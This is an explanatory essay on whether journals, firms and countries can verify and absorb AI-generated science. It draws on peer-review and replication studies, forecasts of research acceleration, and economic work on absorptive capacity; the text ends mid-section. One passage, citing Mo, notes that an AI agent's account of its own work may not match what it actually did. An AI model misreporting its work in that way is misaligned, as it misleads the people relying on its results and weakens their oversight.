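# Can human institutions absorb and verify AI-generated science at scale?

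## The question and its background

AI-generated science means research results whose ideas, experiments, proofs or write-up come mainly from an AI system. As of December 2026, it includes a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that a mathematician at the company Anthropic found the proof with its AI model Claude. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) gives two earlier examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, and Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that writes complete research papers, produced work that passed peer review for a conference workshop in 2025.

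The Riemann proof has 17 million lines of code. Nobody will read all of it, and no set of laboratories could test 200 million protein structures one at a time. The question is whether the institutions that handle scientific results, including journals, firms, regulators and countries, can check output on this scale, use it safely and still understand it.

That question covers producing, checking, using and understanding scientific results. University groups and company laboratories produce results, now often with AI systems doing most of the work. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether a result is correct. Journal referees, teams that repeat experiments and regulators that demand trials all do some of this. Mathematicians can also use a proof checker, a program such as Lean that confirms each step of a proof written in a formal language. Firms, hospitals and government departments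 use the results, as do other researchers who build on them. Understanding means that a person knows why a result holds and where it applies, not just that it is true. Universities do the most to maintain this understanding, through teaching and seminars.

A scientist who spends three years on one experiment does a little of all four, so people seldom needed to separate them. AI makes the separation matter. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics, certified the Riemann proof one day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and left the explanation of its ideas for later. With AlphaFold, the checking lags instead. Biologists can look up a predicted structure that no laboratory has confirmed, and Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 receptor structures in which AlphaFold3 got the overall shape right but often misplaced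 the small molecules that bind to the receptor. The position of those molecules matters a great deal in drug design.

### Peer review and replication before AI

In peer review, other specialists read research before a journal or conference accepts it. *Nature* made outside refereeing compulsory only in 1973. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a fairly typical version in 2021. Authors submitted papers anonymously. An area chair, who oversaw a batch of papers, recommended expert reviewers, and nearly every paper received at least three reviews. The authors had a week to reply, the reviewers discussed the paper, and the area chair recommended a decision, with senior chairs helping on borderline cases. Reviewers in such a system judge what the paper reports but rarely repeat the work.

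To measure how consistent the outcome was, the conference's organisers sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and told neither about the duplication (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the 882 papers; random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were also accepted by the other. Agreement was lowest on which papers to select for special presentation, where the committees picked 29 and 25 papers and had only three in common.

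The evidence on how well reviewers catch mistakes is worse than the evidence on their consistency. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ* three test papers, each with nine planted major methodological errors. The average reviewer found 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Several reviewers together will catch more errors than one, but not proportionally more, because they tend to notice the same ones. In all three test papers, reviewers spotted biased randomisation most often.

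One NeurIPS finding is more encouraging about scale. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since a similar experiment in 2014, yet the rate of disagreement had hardly changed (it was 26% in 2014, on a small sample). The conference managed this by recruiting reviewers, and by 2021 it had more than 9,000 unpaid committee members for 9,122 submissions. Recruiting is easier when submissions grow because more people are writing papers, but papers from AI systems add no human reviewers.

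Replication tests a finding on new data. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports 100 replications that followed a common procedure. For each, a team chose one key result from a published study, asked the original authors for their materials, and wrote a plan for the experiment and the analysis. The original authors and other project members criticised the plan. The team then registered it publicly, ran the study and reported the outcome, and an independent analyst redid the calculations. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications did, and their average effect was half the original size.

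The other 64% were not necessarily false positives, findings that turn out not to be real, because a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in some way that matters. The replication rate also depends on how success is measured. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, while 68% were significant when the old and new data were pooled.

The largest recent test gives a somewhat higher figure. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, published its main results in April 2026. For its replication arm, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims from 164 papers and found a significant result in the original direction for 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Small samples do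 not explain the failures, since the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Thirteen measures of success gave rates from 29% to 75%, so "about half" is a fair but rough summary. The papers date from 2009 to 2018, before language models could write research, so the results provide a baseline for human science.

SCORE also ran two less demanding kinds of check, which the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes from replication. Reproducibility checks repeat the same analysis on the same data, and for 74% of 143 papers they produced at least approximately the published result. Robustness checks apply other reasonable analyses to the same data. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original number. The main obstacle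 was getting the data, which were available for only 24% of the 600 papers the researchers assessed.

Replication rates outside the social sciences vary. The New York Times (2026) described a cancer biology project in which fewer than half of 50 experiments were successfully replicated. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, a review of repeat studies, gives an overall success rate of 54% for 177 studies, with 86% in the health sciences and 29% in psychology. The psychology figure is too low to rely on, because 37 of the studies came from a single document that did not report outcomes clearly. Without that document, the psychology rate is 51%.

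This checking was slow and expensive. SCORE began in 2019 and drew on 865 researchers. Checking also did not advance researchers' careers. The Open Science Collaboration observed that editors and reviewers may dismiss a new test of a published idea as unoriginal. So a large stock of unchecked results existed long before AI, and AI-generated science should be compared with that record rather than with an ideal in which every result had been tested.

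### How much more science, and who checks it

The best-known forecast of how much AI could speed up progress comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century's worth of technological progress within a decade as "more likely than not".

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Forethought estimates that the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold a year, because the efficiency of running AI models improves about tenfold annually and the computing power available for running them grows 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI effort matches human effort, it soon makes up most of the total.

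Scientific progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field advances and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Accounting for both effects, Forethought calculates that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In its conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI reaches parity with humans, which compounds to ten million-fold over the decade. That would far exceed the requirement even if the need for physical experiments and equipment raised it to 10,000-fold.

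The weak point for this question is the link between effort and progress. The basic model makes progress depend on thinking alone, then adds experiments as something that slows it. It has no separate stage for checking whether a result is true. Forethought does expect uneven progress, faster in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, and expects human decisions to fall behind. It asks readers to imagine the last century's technology arriving on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

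Some expect AI to keep people from being swamped by results, because the systems that write papers could also referee them, and checking capacity would then grow along with output. There are signs of this. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page human-written draft proof of a general form of the hypothesis, posted on the same day as the AI proof. About eight hours later, several people had reported problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. AI can also test the checking tools. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that a burst of reported flaws in proof checkers followed. Breitner also describes building a checker that has itself been formally verified.

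Mathematics is a favourable field for verifying AI-generated work. Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0* that, unusually among disciplines, mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof and a computer can confirm one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found the clearest successes where an automatic test, not the model's own assessment, determined which results counted. Elsewhere, the materials needed for a check are often missing. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to repeat a run.

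AI might help most with two of SCORE's three kinds of check: rerunning an analysis and trying a different one. Both are computer work, and AI could greatly reduce the effort they take wherever the data are public. The third, replication, needs new data, often from new participants, and faster analysis doesn't provide that. Predicting which findings would replicate might save some of the work of replication. In SCORE, people did this with 76% to 78% accuracy by the best-performing measures, while none of three automated methods worked consistently. Those methods came from a programme that began in 2019, though, so their results are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

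### Three fears as separate claims

People who worry about AI-generated science tend to voice three fears at once, but any one of them could be true even if the others are false.

A verification bottleneck is a state in which the checking of results, rather than their production, limits how much reliable knowledge the world gains. Mo expects the gap between output and checking to grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years, assuming that AI capability doubles every four to seven months while human checking capacity stays fixed. The forecast is weak because the doubling times measure the length of task an AI agent can complete, not the number of results that need checking, and because the calculation leaves out checking by machines. Better evidence for a bottleneck would be lengthening waits for review, reviewers who catch fewer errors as their load rises, or a sharp rise in new results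 without a matching rise in confirmed ones. Checking that kept pace with output at the same quality would be evidence against one. A long queue alone would not show a bottleneck, since a backlog of papers that nobody needs does little harm.

Unsafe uptake is the use of a result in practice, policy or further research before anyone has adequately checked it. It depends on how users behave, not just on how many results are waiting to be checked. A regulator that refuses every untested drug prevents unsafe uptake however many candidates are waiting, while a hurried company can cause it even when reviewers are available. The fear of unsafe uptake gains support if doctors, officials or engineers act on AI results that later fail more often, or with worse consequences, than they did with human research. It loses support if unchecked results mostly sit unused until somebody tests them.

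The remaining fear is that humans will lose scientific understanding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that the main value of academic mathematics is understanding, though answers are useful too. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but hold that the companies' push to solve them as a benchmark damages mathematics. These are informed judgements about what may happen, not measurements. The fear would be better supported if students who rely on AI learned less, or if specialists still could not explain the results their fields depended on after several years. It would be weaker if people came to understand AI results at a reasonable pace, perhaps with AI systems as teachers.

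The Riemann proof shows that one of these claims can be true without the others. The proof took a day to check, so checking was not a bottleneck, but the work of explaining it had barely begun. In older psychology, many of the findings that later failed to replicate were easy to follow. Still, one problem may make another worse. Cohn holds that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what to ask. If that is right, losing understanding would eventually make uptake less safe as well.

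### Why economists' work bears on this

Absorptive capacity is the ability of a firm or country to recognise, take in and apply knowledge made elsewhere. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who introduced the idea around 1990, argued that it depends largely on what people already know in a field.

To a drug company or a health ministry, a result from an AI system is knowledge made elsewhere, like a rival's patent or a foreign machine. Economists have spent decades measuring who manages to use such knowledge when it is available, how long they need and what they must pay for first. Their evidence comes from actual firms and countries, which makes it a useful test of forecasts that assume more research leads directly to more progress. The comparison is imperfect, because a firm could hire or at least question the engineer behind a foreign machine, whereas Mo stresses that an AI agent's account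 of its own work may not match what it did and that the agent loses nothing by being wrong. There is also a risk particular to AI, because firms have traditionally learned to judge outside research by doing their own, and they are now handing that work to machines.

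## Studies of firms: using outside knowledge takes expertise

Economists long assumed that firms could pick up research results almost for free. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, trace this view to papers from 1959 and 1962. It made economists worry that firms would do too little research, because competitors could copy their findings. If this view were right, firms could read AI-generated results and use the good ones with little trouble.

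Cohen and Levinthal objected that copying takes skill. The central claim of their 1989 paper, as quoted by Aghion and Jaravel (2015) in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, is that research "also enhances the firm's ability to assimilate and exploit existing information". On this account, a company that runs a laboratory makes new discoveries and also learns to recognise and use other people's.

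### Why prior knowledge matters

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) begins with individual memory. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so the more they know about a subject, the more easily they learn and use new material in it. In one experiment the paper cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. The Pascal group had a better grasp of what programming concepts meant. People need a lot of practice on related problems before their knowledge carries over to new ones, and brief exposure to a subject is not enough.

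A firm's absorptive capacity depends on what its employees know and on how well they share it with each other. If a chemist reads about a finding that only a production engineer could use, the firm gains nothing until the engineer hears about it and understands it. Many firms rely on gatekeepers, employees who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues. Gatekeepers help most when outside knowledge is very different from what the rest of the staff know, but their colleagues still need enough background to follow the explanation.

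When a field changes quickly and nobody knows which part of the firm will need the next result, a single gatekeeper works poorly, and Cohen and Levinthal recommended exposing a wider range of staff to outside research. AI-generated science probably puts many firms in this situation, since it arrives quickly and in many fields at once.

Staff also need enough shared knowledge to explain things to one another, but if they all have the same training and vocabulary, they may miss or reject ideas from outside, a habit known as "not invented here" syndrome. It also helps if employees know who else, inside or outside the firm, could use a finding.

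Firms can buy some expertise by hiring specialists, paying consultants or acquiring another company. Cohen and Levinthal thought this had limited value for complex technology, because newcomers do not know the firm's products, routines and contacts, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. They cited earlier research that found long delays before new technical staff were fully integrated.

Neglecting a field early on can shut a firm out of it later, which Cohen and Levinthal called lockout. A firm needs some absorptive capacity to appreciate what more of it would be worth. If it does no research in a new field, it may miss the early signs that the field is becoming valuable and see no reason to start. By the time the value is obvious, the firm has little prior knowledge to build on, and catching up costs more than it would have earlier. Staying out may then be the sensible choice, even if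 entering at the beginning would have been better.

Suppose a drug company buys AI predictions about genes and closes its own genetics group to save money. If the company learned to judge such predictions through the group's research, it has lost that way of learning as well as the group's discoveries. It may not notice until it has spent heavily on a bad prediction. How much it loses depends partly on whether people who stop doing research also lose the ability to judge it.

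### A model of research and learning

Cohen and Levinthal turned the theory into a model of how firms acquire technical knowledge:

z = M + γ(M, β) × (θR + T)

- z is the technical knowledge that the firm can use.
- M is the firm's own research.
- R is its competitors' research, and θ (theta), between 0 and 1, is the share of that research that leaks out.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories.
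- γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, is the firm's absorptive capacity: the fraction of the available outside knowledge that it can use. It rises with M.
- β (beta) is the difficulty of learning from outside knowledge. When β is higher, a given amount of research yields a lower γ, but an extra unit of research makes more difference to it.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose 100 units of outside knowledge are available. A firm with 10 units of its own research can use 20% of them, so it has 30 units in total, including its own. A firm with 20 units of research can use 35%, so it has 55. The second firm's extra 10 units of research give it 25 more units of knowledge. If the supply of outside knowledge rises tenfold, the totals become 210 and 370, and the same extra research gives the second firm 160 more. In this model, a large increase in outside results makes a firm's own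 research more valuable, unless the results are so easy to use that they require no expertise.

The equation has a flaw that matters for AI. A firm that can use 20% of 100 results can also use 20% of 1,000 with the same research effort, because γ does not depend on how much outside knowledge there is. Leahy and Neary call this feature unsatisfactory. They also describe an alternative by the economists Kamien and Zang, in which the outside knowledge a firm can use equals

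(1 − δ) × M^δ × X^(1 − δ)

where M is again the firm's own research, X is the research of its rivals, and δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the difficulty of absorbing it. If δ is 0.5, a tenfold rise in X increases what the firm can use only 3.2 times. To get the full tenfold increase, the firm would have to do ten times as much research itself. This seems a better description of a firm whose specialists must read and judge each result. Neither formula allows for outside results that are false, however.

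When findings leak between competitors, a firm has less reason to make discoveries, since others will benefit, but more reason to do research that helps it learn from those competitors. Cohen and Levinthal used their model to show that the second effect can be larger, which changed how economists thought about leaks. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) challenged this with a model of two competing firms. When one firm becomes better at learning from its rival, the rival has less reason to do research, which leaves less to learn. In Grünfeld's model, the ability to learn raised research spending only if that ability was weakly tied to a firm's own research or the market was small. The objection has less force when outside results come from universities, since they don't do less research when a company learns from it.

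### The test on American manufacturers

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory with data on research spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. The data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, in 151 lines of business, from 1975 to 1977. In a separate survey, research lab managers had rated how relevant eleven scientific fields were to technical progress in their industry, on a seven-point scale. They had also rated the importance of various outside sources of knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms find it harder to learn from basic sciences, such as physics and biology, than from applied ones, such as metallurgy, because basic researchers do not aim their work at a firm's needs.

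The results mostly agreed with the theory. In one estimate, a one-point higher rating for a basic science was associated with extra research spending equal to 0.189% of sales. For an applied science, a higher rating was associated with slightly lower spending. As predicted, knowledge from universities had the strongest association with a firm's own research, followed by knowledge from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, although not all the differences were statistically significant. Computer science was an exception, an applied field whose results resembled those of a basic science. Cohen and Levinthal suggested afterwards that its rapid progress made it hard to keep up with.

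Cohen and Levinthal also examined four broad industries separately. In two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms did more research where more knowledge leaked between competitors. They noted that this was not a direct test of their model.

The study's main weakness is that it did not directly measure how hard learning was, and relied only on the distinction between basic and applied science. Industries that depend on basic science may do more research for reasons other than learning, and data from a single period cannot rule that out. Because the study measured firms' spending rather than their learning, it shows that firms spend as if research helps them learn, but not that it does.

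Later studies looked more directly at firms' use of outside knowledge. Leahy and Neary found a 1998 study by Wakelin especially persuasive. Wakelin used one data set to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators and another to measure other firms' research, and found that the innovators' exports responded more to that research. Leahy and Neary also cite a 1998 case study by Cockburn and Henderson, which found that absorptive capacity was crucial in the pharmaceutical industry. Drug companies had traditionally combined their own research with academic collaborations to decide which leads to fund.

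### Drug companies and genetic predictions

*Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) comes much closer to the problem that AI poses, because it examines what drug companies did with thousands of predictions, most of them wrong. The predictions came from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people who have a disease with that of people who do not. Researchers test positions across the whole genome for variants that are more common among the patients. If a difference passes a very strict statistical test, they report a link between a gene and the disease.

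To a drug company, such a link is a prediction that a drug acting on the gene might treat the disease. The study does not show how the gene contributes to the disease, or even that it does, so the prediction comes without an explanation. Many predictions from AI systems also lack an explanation, though this one comes from a statistical comparison.

Tranchero collected 17,965 links that 1,259 of these studies reported for the first time between 2005 and 2019. Researchers often study the same disease again with greater statistical power. Each new study scans the whole genome, so it retests all the earlier links, including those that no company has pursued. Tranchero therefore counted a link as real if a later study of the disease confirmed it, and as a likely false positive if none did. By this standard, 84.3% of the links were false. The average paper reported 14 new links, of which 12 were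 false.

He then used software to find the genes and diseases named in companies' patent applications, which he took as a sign of early investment. He compared applications before and after a study reported a link between a gene and a disease, using similar unreported gene-disease pairs as a comparison group. He counted a company as having domain knowledge if its scientists had already published research on the gene, even in connection with another disease.

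After a study reported a link, the average number of patent applications on it more than doubled. Over a third of the applications pursued false links, and these did not lead to highly cited patents or new drug molecules. Companies without domain knowledge reacted more strongly to the reports and were disproportionately likely to pursue false links. Companies with domain knowledge made fewer investments, avoided more of the false links, and missed fewer of the real ones.

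A third is a high share to waste, but if companies had spread their applications evenly over the reported links, about 85% would have gone to false ones. So the industry as a whole was already filtering the predictions. Waiting may explain part of this, since a company that held off until the next study could see which links held up.

Tranchero explains the difference between companies with a simple model. A company's estimate of a lead's value is

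V + p + e

where V is the true value, p is the error in the published prediction, which is the same for every company, and e is the company's own error in judging it. Domain knowledge makes e smaller on average. Each company ranks the leads by its estimates, invests in the one at the top, learns its true value and moves down the list until the remaining leads no longer seem worth the cost. A company with large errors passes over good leads early, so the leads still on its list remain attractive for longer. It therefore invests more often and gets less for its money.

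The companies that avoided false links seemed to be those that could apply basic scientific principles to a reported link. The amount a company had published or invested in the past did not explain this ability. Tranchero also found evidence against other explanations, such as personal ties to scientists or generally better management. Still, nobody assigned expertise to companies at random, so the knowledgeable ones may have differed in other ways that he could not measure.

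His test for false positives is also imperfect. It can count a real link as false if a later study misses it, or if the link was reported near the end of the period and had less time to be confirmed. It can also undercount bad leads, because a confirmed link may still be useless for treatment. The study is good evidence of a mild form of unsafe uptake. A company that files a patent application on a false link wastes money, but it has not yet given anyone a drug.

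These figures come from an October 2023 draft. Tranchero's publication list, which he updated in August 2026, includes a 2025 version that a journal had asked him to revise. The abstract on his Wharton School faculty page, *Matteo Tranchero*, still gives the share of resources that went to false positives as about a third.

Even accurate data can lead researchers to worse choices. The Wharton School also summarises a paper by Tranchero and three colleagues on the "streetlight effect", in which people search where the data are instead of where the best answer might be. In an online experiment, telling participants the true value of one project could cut their earnings by 17% and their chance of finding the best project by 54%. This happened when the known project was attractive but not the best. In genetics, data on moderately promising targets delayed valuable discoveries by an average of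 1.6 years. Verifying the data would not solve this problem, because the data were correct.

### What an expert screen can do

The averages from the genetic studies show why the number of experts matters. If a paper has 14 leads and 2 are real, a company without experts that pursues every lead will run 14 expensive projects, or seven for each real lead.

Now suppose, for illustration, that the company has experts who approve 80% of real leads and 25% of false ones. On average, they will approve 1.6 real leads and 3 false ones. The company now needs about three projects to find each real lead, but the experts will sometimes reject a real one.

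If AI produces ten times as many leads of the same quality, the company has 140, of which 20 are real. With the same number of experts, it can still screen only 14 properly. It could ignore the rest, pursue the rest unscreened, or ask the experts to rush through all 140. The table assumes that rushed experts approve 60% of real leads and 50% of false ones.

| Situation | Real leads pursued | False leads pursued | Share that are real |
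|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 leads, no screen | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| 14 leads, all screened | 1.6 | 3 | 35% |
| 140 leads, 14 screened, the rest ignored | 1.6 | 3 | 35% |
| 140 leads, 14 screened, the rest pursued | 19.6 | 111 | 15% |
| 140 leads, all screened in a hurry | 12 | 60 | 17% |

If the company ignores the leads its experts cannot check, it gains nothing from the extra leads, because verification is the bottleneck. If it pursues them all, it finds many more real leads but also has to pay for 111 false ones. Few companies could afford that in drug development, where a new drug takes an average of 10 to 15 years and $2.6 billion, according to figures Tranchero cites. Rushing the checks gives a result in between, but most of the money still goes to false leads.

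The case for expertise is strongest where predictions are often wrong and tests are expensive, as they were in these genetic studies. If half of the AI's leads were real, a company with no experts would need only two projects for each real lead, fewer than the expert company needed in the original case. Similarly, a company that could test an idea for a few dollars would have little reason to pay an expert to screen it first.

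### Whether AI can supply the expertise

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that the people in a firm do the learning. An AI system with broad knowledge of biology might give a small company the background that once required a research department. In their model, the company could then have a high γ with very little research of its own, and much of the argument for in-house research would no longer apply.

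Tranchero cites studies of work such as customer support and writing, in which predictive tools helped novices the most. But he argues that predictions are fairly accurate in many such tasks, whereas innovation involves many false positives and costly tests. He also cites research in which people with more experience in a field were less willing to follow a tool's guidance, so expertise can lead people to reject good advice. In his own data, though, the knowledgeable companies missed fewer of the real links, so they do not seem to have been too sceptical.

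Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, argues that AI changes absorptive capacity by giving a firm a second way to learn. People connect new information to concepts they already hold, while AI systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, including some that no employee would have thought to look for. AI can therefore widen a firm's search and help it combine knowledge from different fields.

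But the firm's staff still need the knowledge to interpret and adjust the AI system, prepare suitable data and fit the system into the firm's work. Good data and experience with AI also build up over time, so firms that invest early benefit later, much as Cohen and Levinthal argued about research. Pedota also warns that firms can rely too heavily on systems whose reasoning is hard to inspect, whose data may be biased and whose information can go out of date.

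Pedota drew these conclusions from a survey of existing research and interviews with experts at eight firms built around AI. Pedota aimed to develop a theory and did not measure whether AI helped the firms choose better leads. A sample of such firms also cannot show what happens to a company that replaces its specialists with AI and fails. The study is reasonable evidence about what firms need to use AI well, but weak evidence that human specialists will remain necessary.

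Suppose an AI screener in the worked example could examine all 140 leads as accurately as the unhurried experts. It would approve 16 real leads and 30 false ones. The shortage of experts would no longer hold the company back, but the company would have 46 leads to test in the laboratory instead of about 5. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, an economic model of innovation, describes the same difficulty, that gains from AI predictions may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity.

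This works only if the screener's mistakes differ from those of the system that produced the leads. If both learned from the same flawed data, the screener may approve the leads that the first system got wrong. In Tranchero's terms, the company's own error e would then repeat the published error p instead of helping to correct it. Human experts can share a mistake too, but a specialist who has studied a gene in the laboratory has some evidence that didn't come from the prediction.

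The expertise a firm needs also depends on the form in which a result arrives. *Inventive Capabilities in the Division of Innovative Labor* (Arora, Cohen and Cunningham, 2018) distinguishes outside inventions from outside knowledge. For a firm that is able to invent, a finished invention can replace some of its own research, while outside knowledge feeds into that research and is worth more to such a firm than to others. An AI-designed drug that has passed clinical trials is close to a finished invention. A list of 140 genes is knowledge, and most of the work is still to come. Cohen and Levinthal similarly expected innovations built into equipment to spread faster than those that require expertise from the user.

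A firm also has to judge the advice it gets from AI. Cohen and Levinthal noted that markets for information often fail because the buyer cannot tell what the information is worth. A company with no geneticists would have the same trouble choosing between two AI systems that rank its drug leads differently. It could compare the systems' past records if enough of their earlier predictions had been tested, but testing them can take years in drug development.

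Tranchero's data end in 2019, before companies could ask a capable language model about a gene. The most useful new study would repeat his comparison on recent links and add a third group of companies that have no research on the gene but use AI to screen the links. If those companies avoided false links as well as companies with prior knowledge did, AI would have supplied the knowledge that companies used to gain from their own research.

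## Studies of countries: how long new knowledge takes to spread

Most countries produce only a small share of the world's new technology, so their growth depends heavily on how well they take in ideas from abroad. If AI speeds up discovery in a few leading countries, the others will have to learn from that work, as a company learns from its rivals' research. Economists have measured how countries did this over the past two centuries.

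### The catch-up equation

Aghion and Jaravel divide a country's productivity growth into innovation, which means making its own advances, and imitation, which means adopting what the leading country already uses:

growth = n(c − 1) + m(1/a − 1)

- n is the rate at which the country innovates, and c is the factor by which an innovation multiplies productivity.
- m is the rate of imitation: the share of the gap with the leading country that it closes each year.
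- a is the country's productivity as a fraction of the leader's. Economists call the leader's level the frontier.

In an invented example, innovation adds 1% a year to a country's productivity (n is 0.1 and c is 1.1), and the country closes 4% of its gap with the frontier each year. If its productivity is 40% of the frontier's, imitation adds 6% and total growth is 7%. At 90%, imitation adds only 0.4% and total growth is 1.4%. A country that is far behind can grow faster because it has more to copy.

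If the frontier grows at 2% a year, this country settles at 80% of the frontier and also grows at 2%. If frontier growth then jumps to 5%, the country still grows at 2% in the first year and falls further behind. The wider gap gives it more to copy, so its growth gradually rises to 5% as well. By then it has slipped to 50% of the frontier, though it is richer than it would have been without the speed-up.

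That result assumes that m is the same however far behind the country is. Aghion and Jaravel describe a model by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes in which m falls as the gap grows, because a country further behind needs more skilled workers to catch up. In another model, the obstacle is a shortage of credit. To see what difference this makes, let m equal 5% multiplied by a. It is then still 4% for a country at 80% of the frontier, but smaller for a country further behind.

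| Frontier growth per year | Where the country settles if m is constant | Where it settles if m shrinks with the gap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 80% of the frontier | 80% of the frontier |
| 5% | 50% | 20% |
| 9% | 33% | Nowhere: its growth cannot exceed 6%, so it keeps falling behind |

A faster-moving frontier helps a country behind it only if that country can keep up its rate of imitation; otherwise the country falls further behind. Aghion and Jaravel add that when a country's absorptive capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may give its firms no extra reason to build that capacity, which resembles the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described in firms. Skilled people may also leave. In a study of American states, spending on research education did more for growth in states near the frontier, while spending on two-year colleges did more in states further behind. Nearly 40% of the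 effect came from skilled workers moving to the more advanced states.

The frontier in this equation is the productivity that the leading country has achieved, so it reflects only ideas that someone has already made work. Unchecked AI results would not move it, however many there were. Forecasts of very fast progress therefore depend on the leading country first absorbing its own AI-generated science, which the equation assumes it has done.

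### Research and education in twelve rich countries

The equation does not specify what determines the rate of imitation. In *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004) tested whether research and education raise it. They used data from 1970 to 1992 on manufacturing industries in twelve countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. For each industry and year, they measured how far each country's productivity was below that of the most productive country. Productivity here means output after allowing for the labour and capital used.

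Griffith and colleagues set out the details in a version from 2000. Leaving out trade, their regression was:

growth = βF + (δ₁ + δ₂R + δ₃H) × gap + ρ₁R + ρ₂H + other factors

F is productivity growth at the frontier, R is the industry's research spending as a share of its output, and H is the share of the country's population with higher education. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the frontier's productivity to the country's. The two ρ (rho) terms measure how much research and education add through innovation, which can benefit a country whatever the size of its gap. The δ (delta) terms measure catch-up, so they matter more when the gap is large. The other factors include lasting differences between countries' industries and shocks that hit every country in the same year.

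In the United States, which led in more industries than any other country, extra research spending worth 1% of output was associated with annual productivity growth about 0.4 percentage points higher. In Finland, where manufacturing productivity averaged just over half the frontier's, the same extra spending was associated with growth 0.95 points higher, and catching up with the frontier accounted for more than half of that increase. The estimated effect of education was also more than twice as large in Finland as in the United States.

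The estimate of δ₁ may be the most relevant to AI. δ₁ is how much a country would catch up simply from being behind, with no research and no higher education. When Griffith and colleagues included both research and education, the estimate was too small to distinguish from zero.

Imports from the leading country had only a weak effect on catch-up and none on innovation, and results for imports from the world as a whole were very similar. On this evidence, countries learn much less from buying advanced products than from research and education. Even an ally with full documents needs time to put them to use. Griffith and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which Britain gave the United States the plans for the jet engine during the Second World War and it took ten months to redraw them to suit American usage.

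These results call for caution because countries did not receive research budgets at random, and firms may spend more on research when they already expect to grow. Kneller (2002), in *Frontier Technology, Absorptive Capacity and Distance*, studied nine industries in twelve OECD countries over almost the same years and found that research raised productivity but did not help transfer technology. He also found strong evidence that productivity depends on education. But when Griffith and colleagues replaced national education figures with figures for each industry, which they had for only six countries, education no longer had a clear effect on catch-up.

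The studies give fairly good support to the view that knowledge does not reach a country merely because it exists, but weaker support to any particular estimate of how much research adds. They cover only rich countries, where even those that lagged behind had universities and engineers.

### How late technologies arrive

Research on adoption lags covers a much wider range of countries. An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years.

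Nobody recorded when most of these technologies first reached each country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how their use grew. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so if telephone use is levelling off in one country while still climbing steeply in another, the second country probably started later. They estimated the general shape of each technology's curve from American data, then found the starting date that best fitted the data for each of the other countries.

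Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gives steam and motor ships as an example. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. The estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, so adoption lagged the patent by 25 to 171 years.

The method works better for averages than for single countries. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their 1,278 estimates because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. The data behind these estimates were too noisy, began long after the technology arrived, or covered civil wars or decolonisation, which disrupted the usual pattern.

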